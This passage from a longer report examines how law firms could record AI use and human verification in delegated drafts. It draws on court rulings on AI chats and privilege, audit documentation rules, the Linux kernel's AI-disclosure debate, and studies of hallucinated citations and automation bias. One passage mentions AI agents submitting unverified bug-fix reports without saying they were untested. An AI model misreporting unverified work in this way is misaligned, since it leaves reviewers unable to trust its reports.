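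In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled on what he believed was a new question in American law. Bradley Heppner was an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports about his possible defenses. Some of what he typed came from his lawyers. Federal agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Heppner said the documents were privileged because he had prepared them to discuss with his lawyers and had later given the lawyers copies.

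Judge Rakoff rejected this for three reasons:

- Claude is not a lawyer, so the exchanges were not between a client and a lawyer.
- Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it collect what users typed, train on it and disclose it to others, including government regulators.
- Heppner did not use Claude for the purpose of obtaining legal advice. His lawyers had not told him to use it, so what mattered was whether he meant to get legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude, when the government asked, replied that it could not give formal legal advice. Rakoff thought this reason was perhaps a closer call.

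Heppner could not make the documents privileged by sending them to his lawyers later. Rakoff added that Heppner had given up any privilege in information from his lawyers by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. The work-product doctrine did not protect the documents either, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy when he wrote them.

The law firm Venable's commentary *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) disputes reports that using AI automatically waives privilege. The opinion supports that objection, because Judge Rakoff wrote that if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude might arguably have worked like a trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent, whose communications the privilege can cover.

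AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs Rakoff's ruling with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result on the day Rakoff announced his ruling from the bench. A woman representing herself in an employment case had used ChatGPT, and her former employer demanded the records. The judge held that the work-product doctrine protected them. He reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, so using it did not hand the material to an opponent.

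The two outcomes are easier to reconcile than they look. The plaintiff in *Warner* represented herself, so nobody else needed to direct her. Telling almost any outsider also normally destroys attorney-client privilege, while work-product protection usually survives unless the material reaches an opponent or becomes much more likely to. The real disagreement is whether typing something into a chatbot counts as telling someone. Rakoff thought it did, at least under the terms Heppner had accepted.

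The student's chat should be safer than Heppner's. The student works for the firm and wrote the prompt for its lawsuit, so even on Rakoff's view the chat was prepared at counsel's request. Judge Martínez-Olguín herself held in 2024, in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, that prompts lawyers wrote to test ChatGPT before suing were opinion work product, so her requirement to save prompts doesn't mean that opponents may read them. The personal account is the main risk. If the student typed in something confidential that the client had told the firm, a court that followed Rakoff might find that the client had lost privilege in that information.

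The work-product doctrine may not protect a lawyer's records from a judge who has found a fake case, even if it protects them from an opponent. Lawyers who defend themselves by describing their research will probably struggle to withhold the records of it. The doctrine also covers only material prepared for litigation. A consultant's prompts for a government report are normally not protected, so an opponent in a later lawsuit could request them like any other business record.

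### Retention and the monitoring of staff

A firm can avoid some of these risks by deleting its logs on a schedule, as long as it expects no lawsuit or investigation that would require keeping them. Microsoft's standard audit log keeps entries for 180 days by default, which may be too short to help in a sanctions inquiry. In *Lexos*, the judge read the briefs several months after the lawyers had filed them, and even longer after they were drafted.

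Firms don't fully control the copies that AI companies hold. In May 2025 the magistrate judge in a copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September and exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, but it covered personal accounts of the kind the student used. The preserved chats could have included drafts from law firms with no part in the dispute. In January 2026 another judge in the case found, in a passage that Rakoff quoted, that users had no substantial privacy interest in chats they had voluntarily given to an AI company.

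Full logs also expose the people who write the prompts. Associates ask chatbots questions they would be embarrassed to ask a partner, so a log looks much like a record of what each associate doesn't know. If a partner reads every prompt, associates may become reluctant to take good advice from AI, as participants did when evaluators watched them in the experiments on AI recommendations, or they may use chatbots on their phones instead. In Europe, data protection law requires employers to have a legal basis for collecting such records and to keep them no longer than necessary.

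A firm could reduce the problem by keeping full logs and letting supervisors open them only when something has gone wrong, much as many employers do with email. But the logs would then be of little help to a partner reviewing a draft before it goes out.

### Audit working papers

Auditors were recording how they reached their conclusions long before chatbots existed. Their working papers contain the tests, evidence and notes behind an audit report. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for these papers in audits of American listed companies.

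The PCAOB's documentation standard, AS 1215, requires an audit file to be clear enough that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job can tell what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work and when they finished, and who reviewed it and when. If auditors inspected documents, the file must identify which ones, so "contracts reviewed" would not be enough.

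Local counsel in Kansas is close to the reader that AS 1215 describes, an experienced professional who had nothing to do with the work. A file built to the same standard would contain information that is missing from the PDF that arrives at noon. It would list the eight cases and record who read each one, when, and what they concluded. It would also show whether the partner had reviewed that work or only the finished prose.

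Under AS 1201, the standard on supervision, supervisors should review whether the team did and documented the work, whether the work met its objectives and whether the results support the conclusions. How closely they review it should depend on the risk of a serious error, the nature of the task and the knowledge and skill of the person who did it. To apply the same reasoning to an AI tool, which isn't a member of the team, a supervisor needs to know which work the tool did.

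The rules also limit tampering. After a short period for assembling the file, auditors may add to it but not delete anything, and each addition must carry a date, a name and a reason. Firms keep the file for seven years. Even so, staff at Deloitte's Canadian firm backdated their sign-offs by changing the dates on their computers, and the PCAOB fined the firm $350,000 in 2021. A record of who reviewed what is only as reliable as the system that dates it, and a typed checklist in a law firm would be easier to fake.

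Regulators have so far mostly applied these duties to AI without creating new ones. In July 2024, PCAOB staff reported that the audit firms they had spoken to still held people responsible for work done with generative AI and expected supervisors to review it like any other work. In June 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on documenting AI tools, both when a firm approves one and when a team uses it. The Council also found that the six largest firms were not formally measuring how automated tools affected audit quality.

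Auditors have an unusual reason to keep such files, because inspectors read a sample of them even when nothing has gone wrong, whereas a lawyer's file normally stays private. Auditors also have less legal protection. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the US Supreme Court refused to give them anything like the work-product protection that lawyers have. Auditors still write detailed papers knowing that a regulator or an opponent may read them, which weakens the argument that records are too dangerous to keep.

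### Sign-offs and AI tags in the Linux kernel

Changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, also pass through long chains of people. A developer emails a proposed change, called a patch, to a maintainer of that part of the code. If the maintainer accepts it, it moves up through other maintainers to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. The developer and each maintainer who passes the patch on add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. Separate lines name the people who reviewed or tested it.

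A sign-off certifies that the signer has the right to submit the code under the project's license, not that the code works, which is one reason there are separate lines for review and testing. A lawyer's signature on a brief carries all of these meanings at once, so a judge can't tell which the lawyer had in mind.

The Linux kernel project added rules for AI-written patches when they became common. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, bars AI agents from adding a sign-off, because only a human can legally make that certification. The sign-off identifies the person responsible for the patch, who must review all the AI-generated code before submitting it. Contributors must also label the patch's origin with an "Assisted-by" line that names the AI tool and model version.

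In July 2026 the developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening the origin label to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), because naming the model advertised a company's product and gave reviewers almost no information. Corbet (2026) circulated the proposal in the patch *coding-assistants* and noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the labels before accepting patches. The patch shows how the chain works, with Brauner's sign-off followed by three lines from reviewers and then Corbet's sign-off.

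Another developer, Layton (2026), wanted to drop the labelling requirement, arguing that not everyone followed it and nobody had explained what the information was for. Kroah-Hartman (2026), one of the most senior maintainers, replied that he wanted to know when someone had used AI so that he could review the patch accordingly. If he suspected that someone had left out the label, he could ask, and "if they lie, well, that's on them".

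Other developers thought that the label recorded the wrong fact. Hildenbrand (2026) wanted to know how much of the work AI had done. His examples ranged from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Konstantin Ryabitsev showed in reply to Corbet that an agent could easily add a note listing its tasks, such as design, code generation or tests. A reviewer could use such a note, because code whose author used AI only for the tests needs a different kind of review from code whose author used it for the design.

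The project adopted the shorter label, but few people used it. In October the developer Sasha Levin proposed removing it, and Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) gives his figures. About 10% of the 18,533 changes in a forthcoming version had the label, though developers believed AI use was much wider. If AI had helped with half of the changes, 44% of the unlabelled ones would have been AI-assisted. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the label.

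Laurent Pinchart, another developer, argued that the project should state clear expectations about AI even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied that what mattered was whether developers understood their code, and he called restrictions on particular tools idiotic. His reply is a good argument against banning AI, but Pinchart's point also applies to disclosure, which still lets developers use any tool.

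In mid-October, Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the tag requirement seemed certain to be removed, and the current Linux kernel documentation no longer has it. AI agents still may not sign off on patches, and the human submitter is still fully responsible for them. AI now also reviews patches, with several models run on each one to filter out false reports, so a reviewer's comment on an AI-written patch may also come from AI.

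Linux kernel contributors are supposed to explain how they made a patch. The kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* suggests naming the tools and, if a few prompts produced most of the code, including the prompts. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers agreed that this information should go in the cover letter (the email that introduces a set of patches), not in the permanent description of each change.

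Where information about tools is recorded determines who will have it later. In an earlier debate reported by LWN, a Linux news site, Jakub Kicinski argued that details about tools mattered only during the review. Kees Cook came to think that a permanent label would help if the project had to find every patch made with a particular tool. LPAR, a blog critical of the change, makes the same complaint about finding the source of defects. Cook's point seems right in principle, but such a search would miss most of the patches if only 10% of changes were labeled.

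Copyright is another reason to record origin, separate from quality. LPAR warns that unlabeled AI code will make the kernel's license unenforceable, because American copyright doesn't protect text that AI generated on its own. That seems overstated for a project with decades of human-written code, but the issue could matter to a consultancy that sells its reports.

The kernel's instructions for AI agents that fix bugs now require something closer to a verification record. For any nontrivial bug, the agent must try to write a test that reproduces the bug, then confirm that the fix works. It must state explicitly if it couldn't reproduce the bug or couldn't build or test the fix, because maintainers were losing too much time to unverified reports.

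## What a supervisor needs to know to check a draft

Provenance information matters to oversight only if it would change what the supervisor checks, returns or refuses to sign. For example, when an AI agent admits that it couldn't test a Linux fix, the maintainer can run the test or send the patch back.

The same fact can change how one supervisor checks a draft and make no difference to another. If a partner opens every case cited in a brief, as courts expect of anyone who signs one, however it was drafted, learning that a chatbot suggested the cases doesn't change that part of the review. A partner with one evening to check twelve pages has to choose where to start, and would start with the sixth case after learning that nobody had opened it. Learning that the student wrote the outline on a Tuesday wouldn't change what either partner does.

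### Spot checks, labels and earlier checks

Suppose a brief has 30 citations, and that 1% of citations are wrong in human drafts and 10% in unchecked AI drafts. These rates are invented. On average, the human draft would contain 0.3 wrong citations and the AI draft 3.

The partner has time to check five citations, picked at random. If exactly three of the 30 are wrong, the chance of finding at least one of them is:

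1 − C(27, 5) / C(30, 5) = 1 − 80,730 / 142,506 = 0.43

Suppose a brief has 30 citations, three of them bad, and a partner checks five at random before signing. There are C(30, 5) ways to pick five citations, and C(27, 5) of them include only good ones, so the chance that the partner misses all three bad citations is C(27, 5)/C(30, 5), or about 57%. For a 90% chance of finding at least one, the partner would have to check 16 citations. For a 90% chance of finding all three, the partner would have to check 29.

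Suppose an associate checks the whole AI draft first and catches nine errors in ten. The average falls to 0.3, the same as in the human draft.

The table shows how many errors the partner should expect, depending on what information the partner has. It assumes that associates check half of the AI drafts in this way, and compares an office where half of all drafts involve AI with one where 95% do.

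| What the partner knows | Expected errors if 50% of drafts involve AI | Expected errors if 95% do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | 1.58 |
| A person drafted it without AI | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| AI drafted it | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| AI drafted it and an associate checked it | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| AI drafted it and nobody checked it | 3.00 | 3.00 |

In the first office, an origin label indicating AI use raises the partner's estimate of expected errors by about 70%, which might justify an extra hour of checking. In the second office, it raises the estimate by only 4%, because the partner already assumed that AI was involved. A label indicating that a person wrote the draft would still be informative there, if true, but it would apply to only one draft in twenty. The verification record is equally useful in both offices because it separates drafts with 0.3 expected errors from drafts with 3.

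A record that covers individual citations is better still. Suppose the associate ran out of time after checking 25 of the 30. On average, about 0.25 errors remain among those 25, and 0.5 among the other five. A partner who checks the five that the associate didn't reach can therefore expect to find four times as many errors as one who picks five of the 30 at random, since a random five would contain only 0.125 errors on average.

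### Measured error rates of legal AI tools

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) provide the most useful measurements for this example. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the volume and page.

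GPT-3.5 models got about 25% of citations wrong by this measure. An early GPT-4o model from mid-2024 got 1.23% wrong, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.57% wrong. At those rates, a brief with 30 citations would contain on average about 7.5, 0.4 and 2 errors, respectively.

The hypothetical 10% rate is therefore somewhat high for GPT-5.1, but the measured rate leaves out invented quotations and real cases cited for points they don't support. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, but these results are a reason not to assume that each release improves on the last. The later models also put more citations in each brief, so errors per brief can increase even if the error rate doesn't.

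The worst of these models has an error rate about 20 times that of the best, which is twice the hypothetical gap between AI and people. If someone has measured the tool's error rate, a partner would learn more from its name and version than from a label that just said "AI".

Specialized products make errors too. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a preregistered test in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and a separate study in which general-purpose models did so at least 58% of the time. Those rates are per query, so they can't replace the 10% per citation in the example. Outside law, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that even systems with a search tool fabricated 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited.

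The 1% rate for human drafts has less support. Liu and colleagues' citation-checking software found more than ten typos in the citations of appeal briefs filed before 2022, but that doesn't show how often people make such errors. Lawyers working without AI may also do worse than the example assumes. *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (Scott, 2025) reports that four AI products scored higher than practising lawyers on 200 legal research questions set by the company Vals AI. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) says that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, so the published scores may overstate how well the industry's products perform. The specialized tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT for supporting their answers with valid sources, according to Mondaq's *Human vs machine vs legal machine*.

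If people got 5% of citations wrong instead of 1%, an unchecked AI draft would have only twice as many wrong citations as a human one. An origin label would be less useful, and an earlier check of the human draft would be more useful.

### Whether labels help reviewers find errors

The calculation assumes that a partner who learns that AI was used will check more carefully. People often say they read AI text more critically, according to *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), but no experiment seems to have measured whether lawyers find more errors in a brief when they know AI drafted it. The evidence comes from other work, mainly programming, judging arguments and medicine.

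The most encouraging result is from *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024). Its 28 participants, mostly students, had 20 minutes for each of three programming tasks, all containing faulty code from the AI tool GitHub Copilot. Researchers told half of them that AI had written the code. The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the other group, and reported more effort. Eleven of the 14 uninformed participants had not realized that the code came from AI.

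That is a useful improvement, but the sample was small and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). All the programmers also knew they had to find and fix bugs, while a partner reading a finished brief may expect to find nothing wrong. The informed programmers spent less time reading the document describing what the code should do. A lawyer who spent less time on the client's earlier filings could miss a needless concession.

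*Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people to rate the logic of comments, some of which contained fallacies. Among 415 participants who correctly recalled their label, fallacious comments received an average rating of 2.48 with an AI label, 2.35 with no label and 3.35 with a human label. The human label made readers much more lenient, while the AI label made them no stricter than having no label did. That would be a problem in a firm that labels only its AI drafts, because readers may come to treat an unlabeled draft as human work.

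The two results are compatible if people judge a text more leniently when they believe a person wrote it. Most of the uninformed programmers seem to have believed a person was the author, and the AI label would have corrected them. Readers of unlabeled comments may already have been wary.

In medicine, whether advice is labeled as coming from AI seems to matter less than whether it is right. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice but researchers presented some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from AI or from a person.

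Many other labeling experiments measure how much people believe what they read. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), for example, British adults thought an article was less accurate when it had an AI label. But a partner who trusts a brief less because of a label still has to find out which citation is false.

### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who knows that a draft came from AI may accept its errors because of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

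The experiment closest to a partner approving a draft involved doctors answering patients' messages. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts without editing them, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. The doctors apparently knew that AI had written the drafts, so an origin label would not have helped them.

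Seniority gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists judged 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

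Other experts have been harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgment because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Those 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone must have been higher. Under time pressure, the experts gave up correct judgments about as often, but their errors seemed larger.

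*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these experiments, tested what makes reviewers careless by having 2,784 people check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. People who were skeptical of AI found errors more reliably than people who liked it.

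Having to correct errors could have the same effect on a partner. If rejecting a citation at nine in the evening means finding a replacement before midnight, the partner has a reason to decide the citation is good enough. Being able to return the draft to the associate would remove some of that pressure, if the deadline allows it.

Showing reviewers the source is only a partial remedy. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease. The physicians first answered on their own. They then saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

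When the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one seemed to. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers with plausible sources may have come from harder questions. The result still resembles a problem in law, where a real case with a plausible passage can be more misleading than a case that doesn't exist.

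### What published disclosure schemes record

Several organizations have published forms or statements for describing AI's part in a piece of work, mostly to give proper credit and be open with readers. It would be unfair to judge these schemes by whether they help a partner review a brief, but a law firm can use the decision test to identify which of their fields it could borrow.

IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* introduces the AI Attribution Toolkit, which generates a statement from the answers to three questions. The questions cover how much of the work the person did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. IBM calls the toolkit a first pass at a voluntary standard and acknowledges that it relies on users' honesty.

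Weaver's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework* offers 14 headings for disclosing AI use in academic work. One covers the tools, their versions and the dates of use, another covers privacy and security, and most of the others cover tasks such as collecting information or editing. Authors include only the headings that apply, and omit the statement if they used no AI. None of the headings is for recording who checked the AI's output. One of Weaver's sample statements describes using Microsoft Copilot to verify themes in survey responses, but doesn't mention whether a person checked Copilot's work.

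Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, propose a scheme for mathematical research that describes AI's contribution separately from how anyone verified the result. It has four levels for checking the reasoning:

- A-0: no person or proof-checking software has completely checked it.
- A-1: the authors or their collaborators have checked the whole argument.
- A-2: a qualified outsider has checked it.
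- A-3: proof-checking software has verified it.

Authors do not reach A-1 just by accepting responsibility for the paper. Likewise, a brief that a lawyer signed without reading would stay at A-0. The scheme also rates a result by its weakest essential part, so a theorem that depends on one unchecked step is still provisional.

| Field | Found in | What a supervisor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
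| Share of the work done by AI | IBM Research | Very little, because it doesn't identify the risky parts |
| Tasks done by AI | IBM Research, Weaver, Tian and Narayanan | Choose the kind of check, such as opening cases or looking for missing arguments |
| Tool, version and date | Weaver | Look up known weaknesses and find other drafts made with the same tool |
| Privacy and security | Weaver | Decide whether to contact the client |
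| Name of reviewer | IBM Research | Ask that person what they checked |
| Level of verification | Tian and Narayanan | Start with whatever nobody has checked |

The share of work done by AI is the weakest field, and Tian and Narayanan argue against giving percentages at all. The figure depends on whether one counts time, words, proof steps or importance. An employee interviewed by He and Do for *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases* said, "100% of the text is AI, but the thoughts are mine". In *Lexos*, by contrast, ChatGPT had supplied few of the words but most of the citations.

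He and Do interviewed 12 people who work on AI products at a large company. One had designed a data management tool with something closer to a verification record. Colored dots distinguish entries the AI added automatically, entries that need human review and entries a person has approved. A colleague reported that users wanted to see the name of the last human reviewer so they could ask that person for context. The dots disappear when the data goes into use, which keeps the table tidy but removes the information when somebody outside the team might need it.

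### A minimum hand-off record

A record for delegated drafts needs few fields, because the person filling it in is busy and the person reading it has a deadline. Five seem worth the trouble:

- **Passages not yet checked.** The supervisor can check these first, return them or refuse to sign until someone has checked them.
- **Source for each claim.** This means a page of a case, a clause of a contract or an email from the client. A claim without a source goes back to the drafter. Under the 48-hour arrangement in *Lifetime Well*, local counsel gets the legal sources with the draft.
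- **Who checked it.** The entry should also state when the person checked it, what they found, and whether they only confirmed that a case exists or also read it and looked for later decisions overturning it.
- **Tool used.** The entry should name the task as well as the product. If AI chose the arguments, the supervisor has a reason to look for missing ones.
- **Confidential material entered.** This has no bearing on whether the draft is right. It belongs in the record because the supervisor may have to speak to the client, and may want to do so before signing.

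The fields on passages, sources and checks would be just as useful for a draft written entirely by people. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) quotes a software product team member who wanted colleagues to "keep track of who signed off on what". A blank name field would have exposed the misunderstanding between the two firms in *Lacey* about who had checked the citations.

For the packaging brief, the record might look like this:

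| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Not yet checked | Cases 6, 7 and 8; the contract price in the damages section |
| Sources | Copies of cases 1 to 5 attached, relevant pages marked; none yet for the price |
| Checked by | Student confirmed that cases 1 to 3 exist; associate read cases 1 to 5 on 10 June and found that they support the argument; nobody has looked for later decisions overturning them |
| Tool used | Public chatbot, for the outline and the list of cases |
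| Confidential material | Student entered the client's account of the dispute from a personal account |

Local counsel could use this record even at noon on the day of filing. They would start with the three unread cases and the missing contract page, then search for later decisions on all eight cases. The partner in Chicago should have seen the entry about confidential material and called the client long before then.

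The record leaves out the student's full chat, the number of drafts, the share of AI text and a watermark score. Few of these would change what local counsel checks that afternoon, though they could help an investigation if something goes wrong, and a firm may have other reasons to keep them.

If a field in the record is blank, the supervisor should assume that nobody has done that check. That way, the supervisor is not misled when a drafter forgets to fill in the record, and the drafter gains nothing by leaving out an awkward answer.

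### A paragraph reused from an old brief

Suppose the associate, without using AI, copies a paragraph citing four cases from a brief that the firm filed two years ago. The associate could honestly write "none" under "tool used", although somebody may have drafted the original paragraph with a chatbot. In *Lexos*, two paragraphs containing false quotations moved from one brief to another in this way.

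The field should therefore record any tool or earlier document used. The entry would then read "copied from the 2024 brief", and the supervisor would know to ask whether anyone had checked that brief. The brief's hand-off record, if it survives, may show that a colleague read all four cases in 2024. The colleague's finding that the cases exist still holds if nobody has changed the citations since.

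Other parts of the old check are out of date. A court may have overturned one of the cases, and a case that supported the argument on the old facts may not support it on the new ones. Both points belong under "not yet checked", and if the old record is missing, the whole paragraph belongs there.

### An agent that checks its own citations

Suppose an AI agent researches a brief, drafts it, checks its own 30 citations and reports that all are correct. The agent can fill in every field of the record in seconds, including a source for each claim and a finding for each check.

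If the agent searched a case-law database and its log contains the results, the supervisor has good evidence that the cases exist. But judging whether a case supports a sentence requires interpretation. AI systems are also less reliable at some parts of a citation check than at others. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and had AI agents look for them. An agent running GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors. It found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Nearly six in ten of the passages it flagged were false alarms. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 raised far fewer false alarms but found only 62.8% of the errors.

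If an agent caught 84.4% of the three expected errors in the hypothetical AI draft, about 0.5 would remain, which is not much worse than after the associate's check. That estimate is probably too optimistic for an agent checking its own work, because the planted errors came from someone else, and an agent that misread a case while drafting may misread it the same way when checking.

A second agent is not fully independent either if it starts from the first one's draft. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) gave AI models wrong draft answers to questions they answered correctly on their own. GPT-4o mini switched to a wrong answer 26.6% of the time when the draft supposedly came from a teammate and 25.0% when it came from "an unverified tool", compared with 1.6% when there was no draft. Instructing the model to put the evidence ahead of the draft hardly helped. A newer model,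 Kimi K2.6, switched to a wrong answer on 4.3% to 8.6% of questions, depending on how the draft's source was labeled. A sensible citation check would have the second agent describe what each case decided before it sees the sentence in the brief.

Using different AI systems to check a draft also helps. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single AI reviewer caught 71 of them, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Several AI reviewers might similarly approve a brief that lacks the client's best argument. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would take up a supervisor's time.

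The hand-off record should therefore name the agent under "who checked it", along with the method it used. The supervisor should count the searches for whether the cases exist as done, but list the agent's readings of its own cases as not yet checked by a person, which would keep them at A-0 on Tian and Narayanan's scale.

### Cost, false assurance and box-ticking

Recording each check on a form takes much less time than the checking itself, which lawyers already owe the court. If reading a case against the sentence that cites it takes ten minutes, 30 citations take five hours. Writing down the page and the result at 30 seconds each adds 15 minutes. These times are guesses, but recording would have to be far slower to take up most of the time.

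Checking could still use up much of the time that AI saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes this problem in a study of 146,000 patient conversations. Evidence on medical notes suggests that checking can be worth the time. According to the review *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That reduction is close to the nine in ten errors that the invented associate catches. In a simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI draft. A legal case takes longer to read than a clinical note, so a firm might reasonably require the full record for court filings and only the list of unchecked passages for internal memos.

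A more serious objection is that a record can give false assurance. A partner who sees a colleague's name beside every citation may stop checking, as the senior associate at Pinsent Masons nearly did after the partner's approval. Suppose nobody did any of the checks listed in one record out of five. A draft with a complete record would then contain 0.84 errors on average, almost three times as many as if every record were true, though still far fewer than the 3 in an unchecked AI draft.

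The partner can deal with this by opening a few sources that the record lists as checked, as well as those it lists as unchecked. Checking five sources finds at least one of three errors only 43% of the time, but the odds improve over repeated drafts from the same associate. If each draft has a false record and three bad citations, checking five in each gives a 90% chance of catching the associate by the fourth draft. Spot checks are therefore much better at finding out whose records a partner can trust than at showing that a particular brief is free of errors. Repeated checks would have been little help in *Lifetime Well*, where the clerk was new.

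LSU's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Responsibility Statement* lets writers choose from a list of AI uses, then has them all include the same sentence stating that they have verified every AI output. The sentence makes the writer responsible, but a supervisor can't use it to decide what to check, because careless writers will include it too.

Listing the unchecked passages is harder to do by rote because the list differs from draft to draft. Drafters will list them honestly only if doing so doesn't get them into trouble. IBM Research found that some of its developers avoided tagging AI-assisted code out of embarrassment, and admitting AI use can make colleagues trust a drafter less. An associate may find it easier to write "I haven't read cases 6 to 8" than "a chatbot wrote this", since running out of time is an ordinary problem. But if the partner responds by shouting, the associate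 will probably write next time that every case has been read, even if that isn't true.
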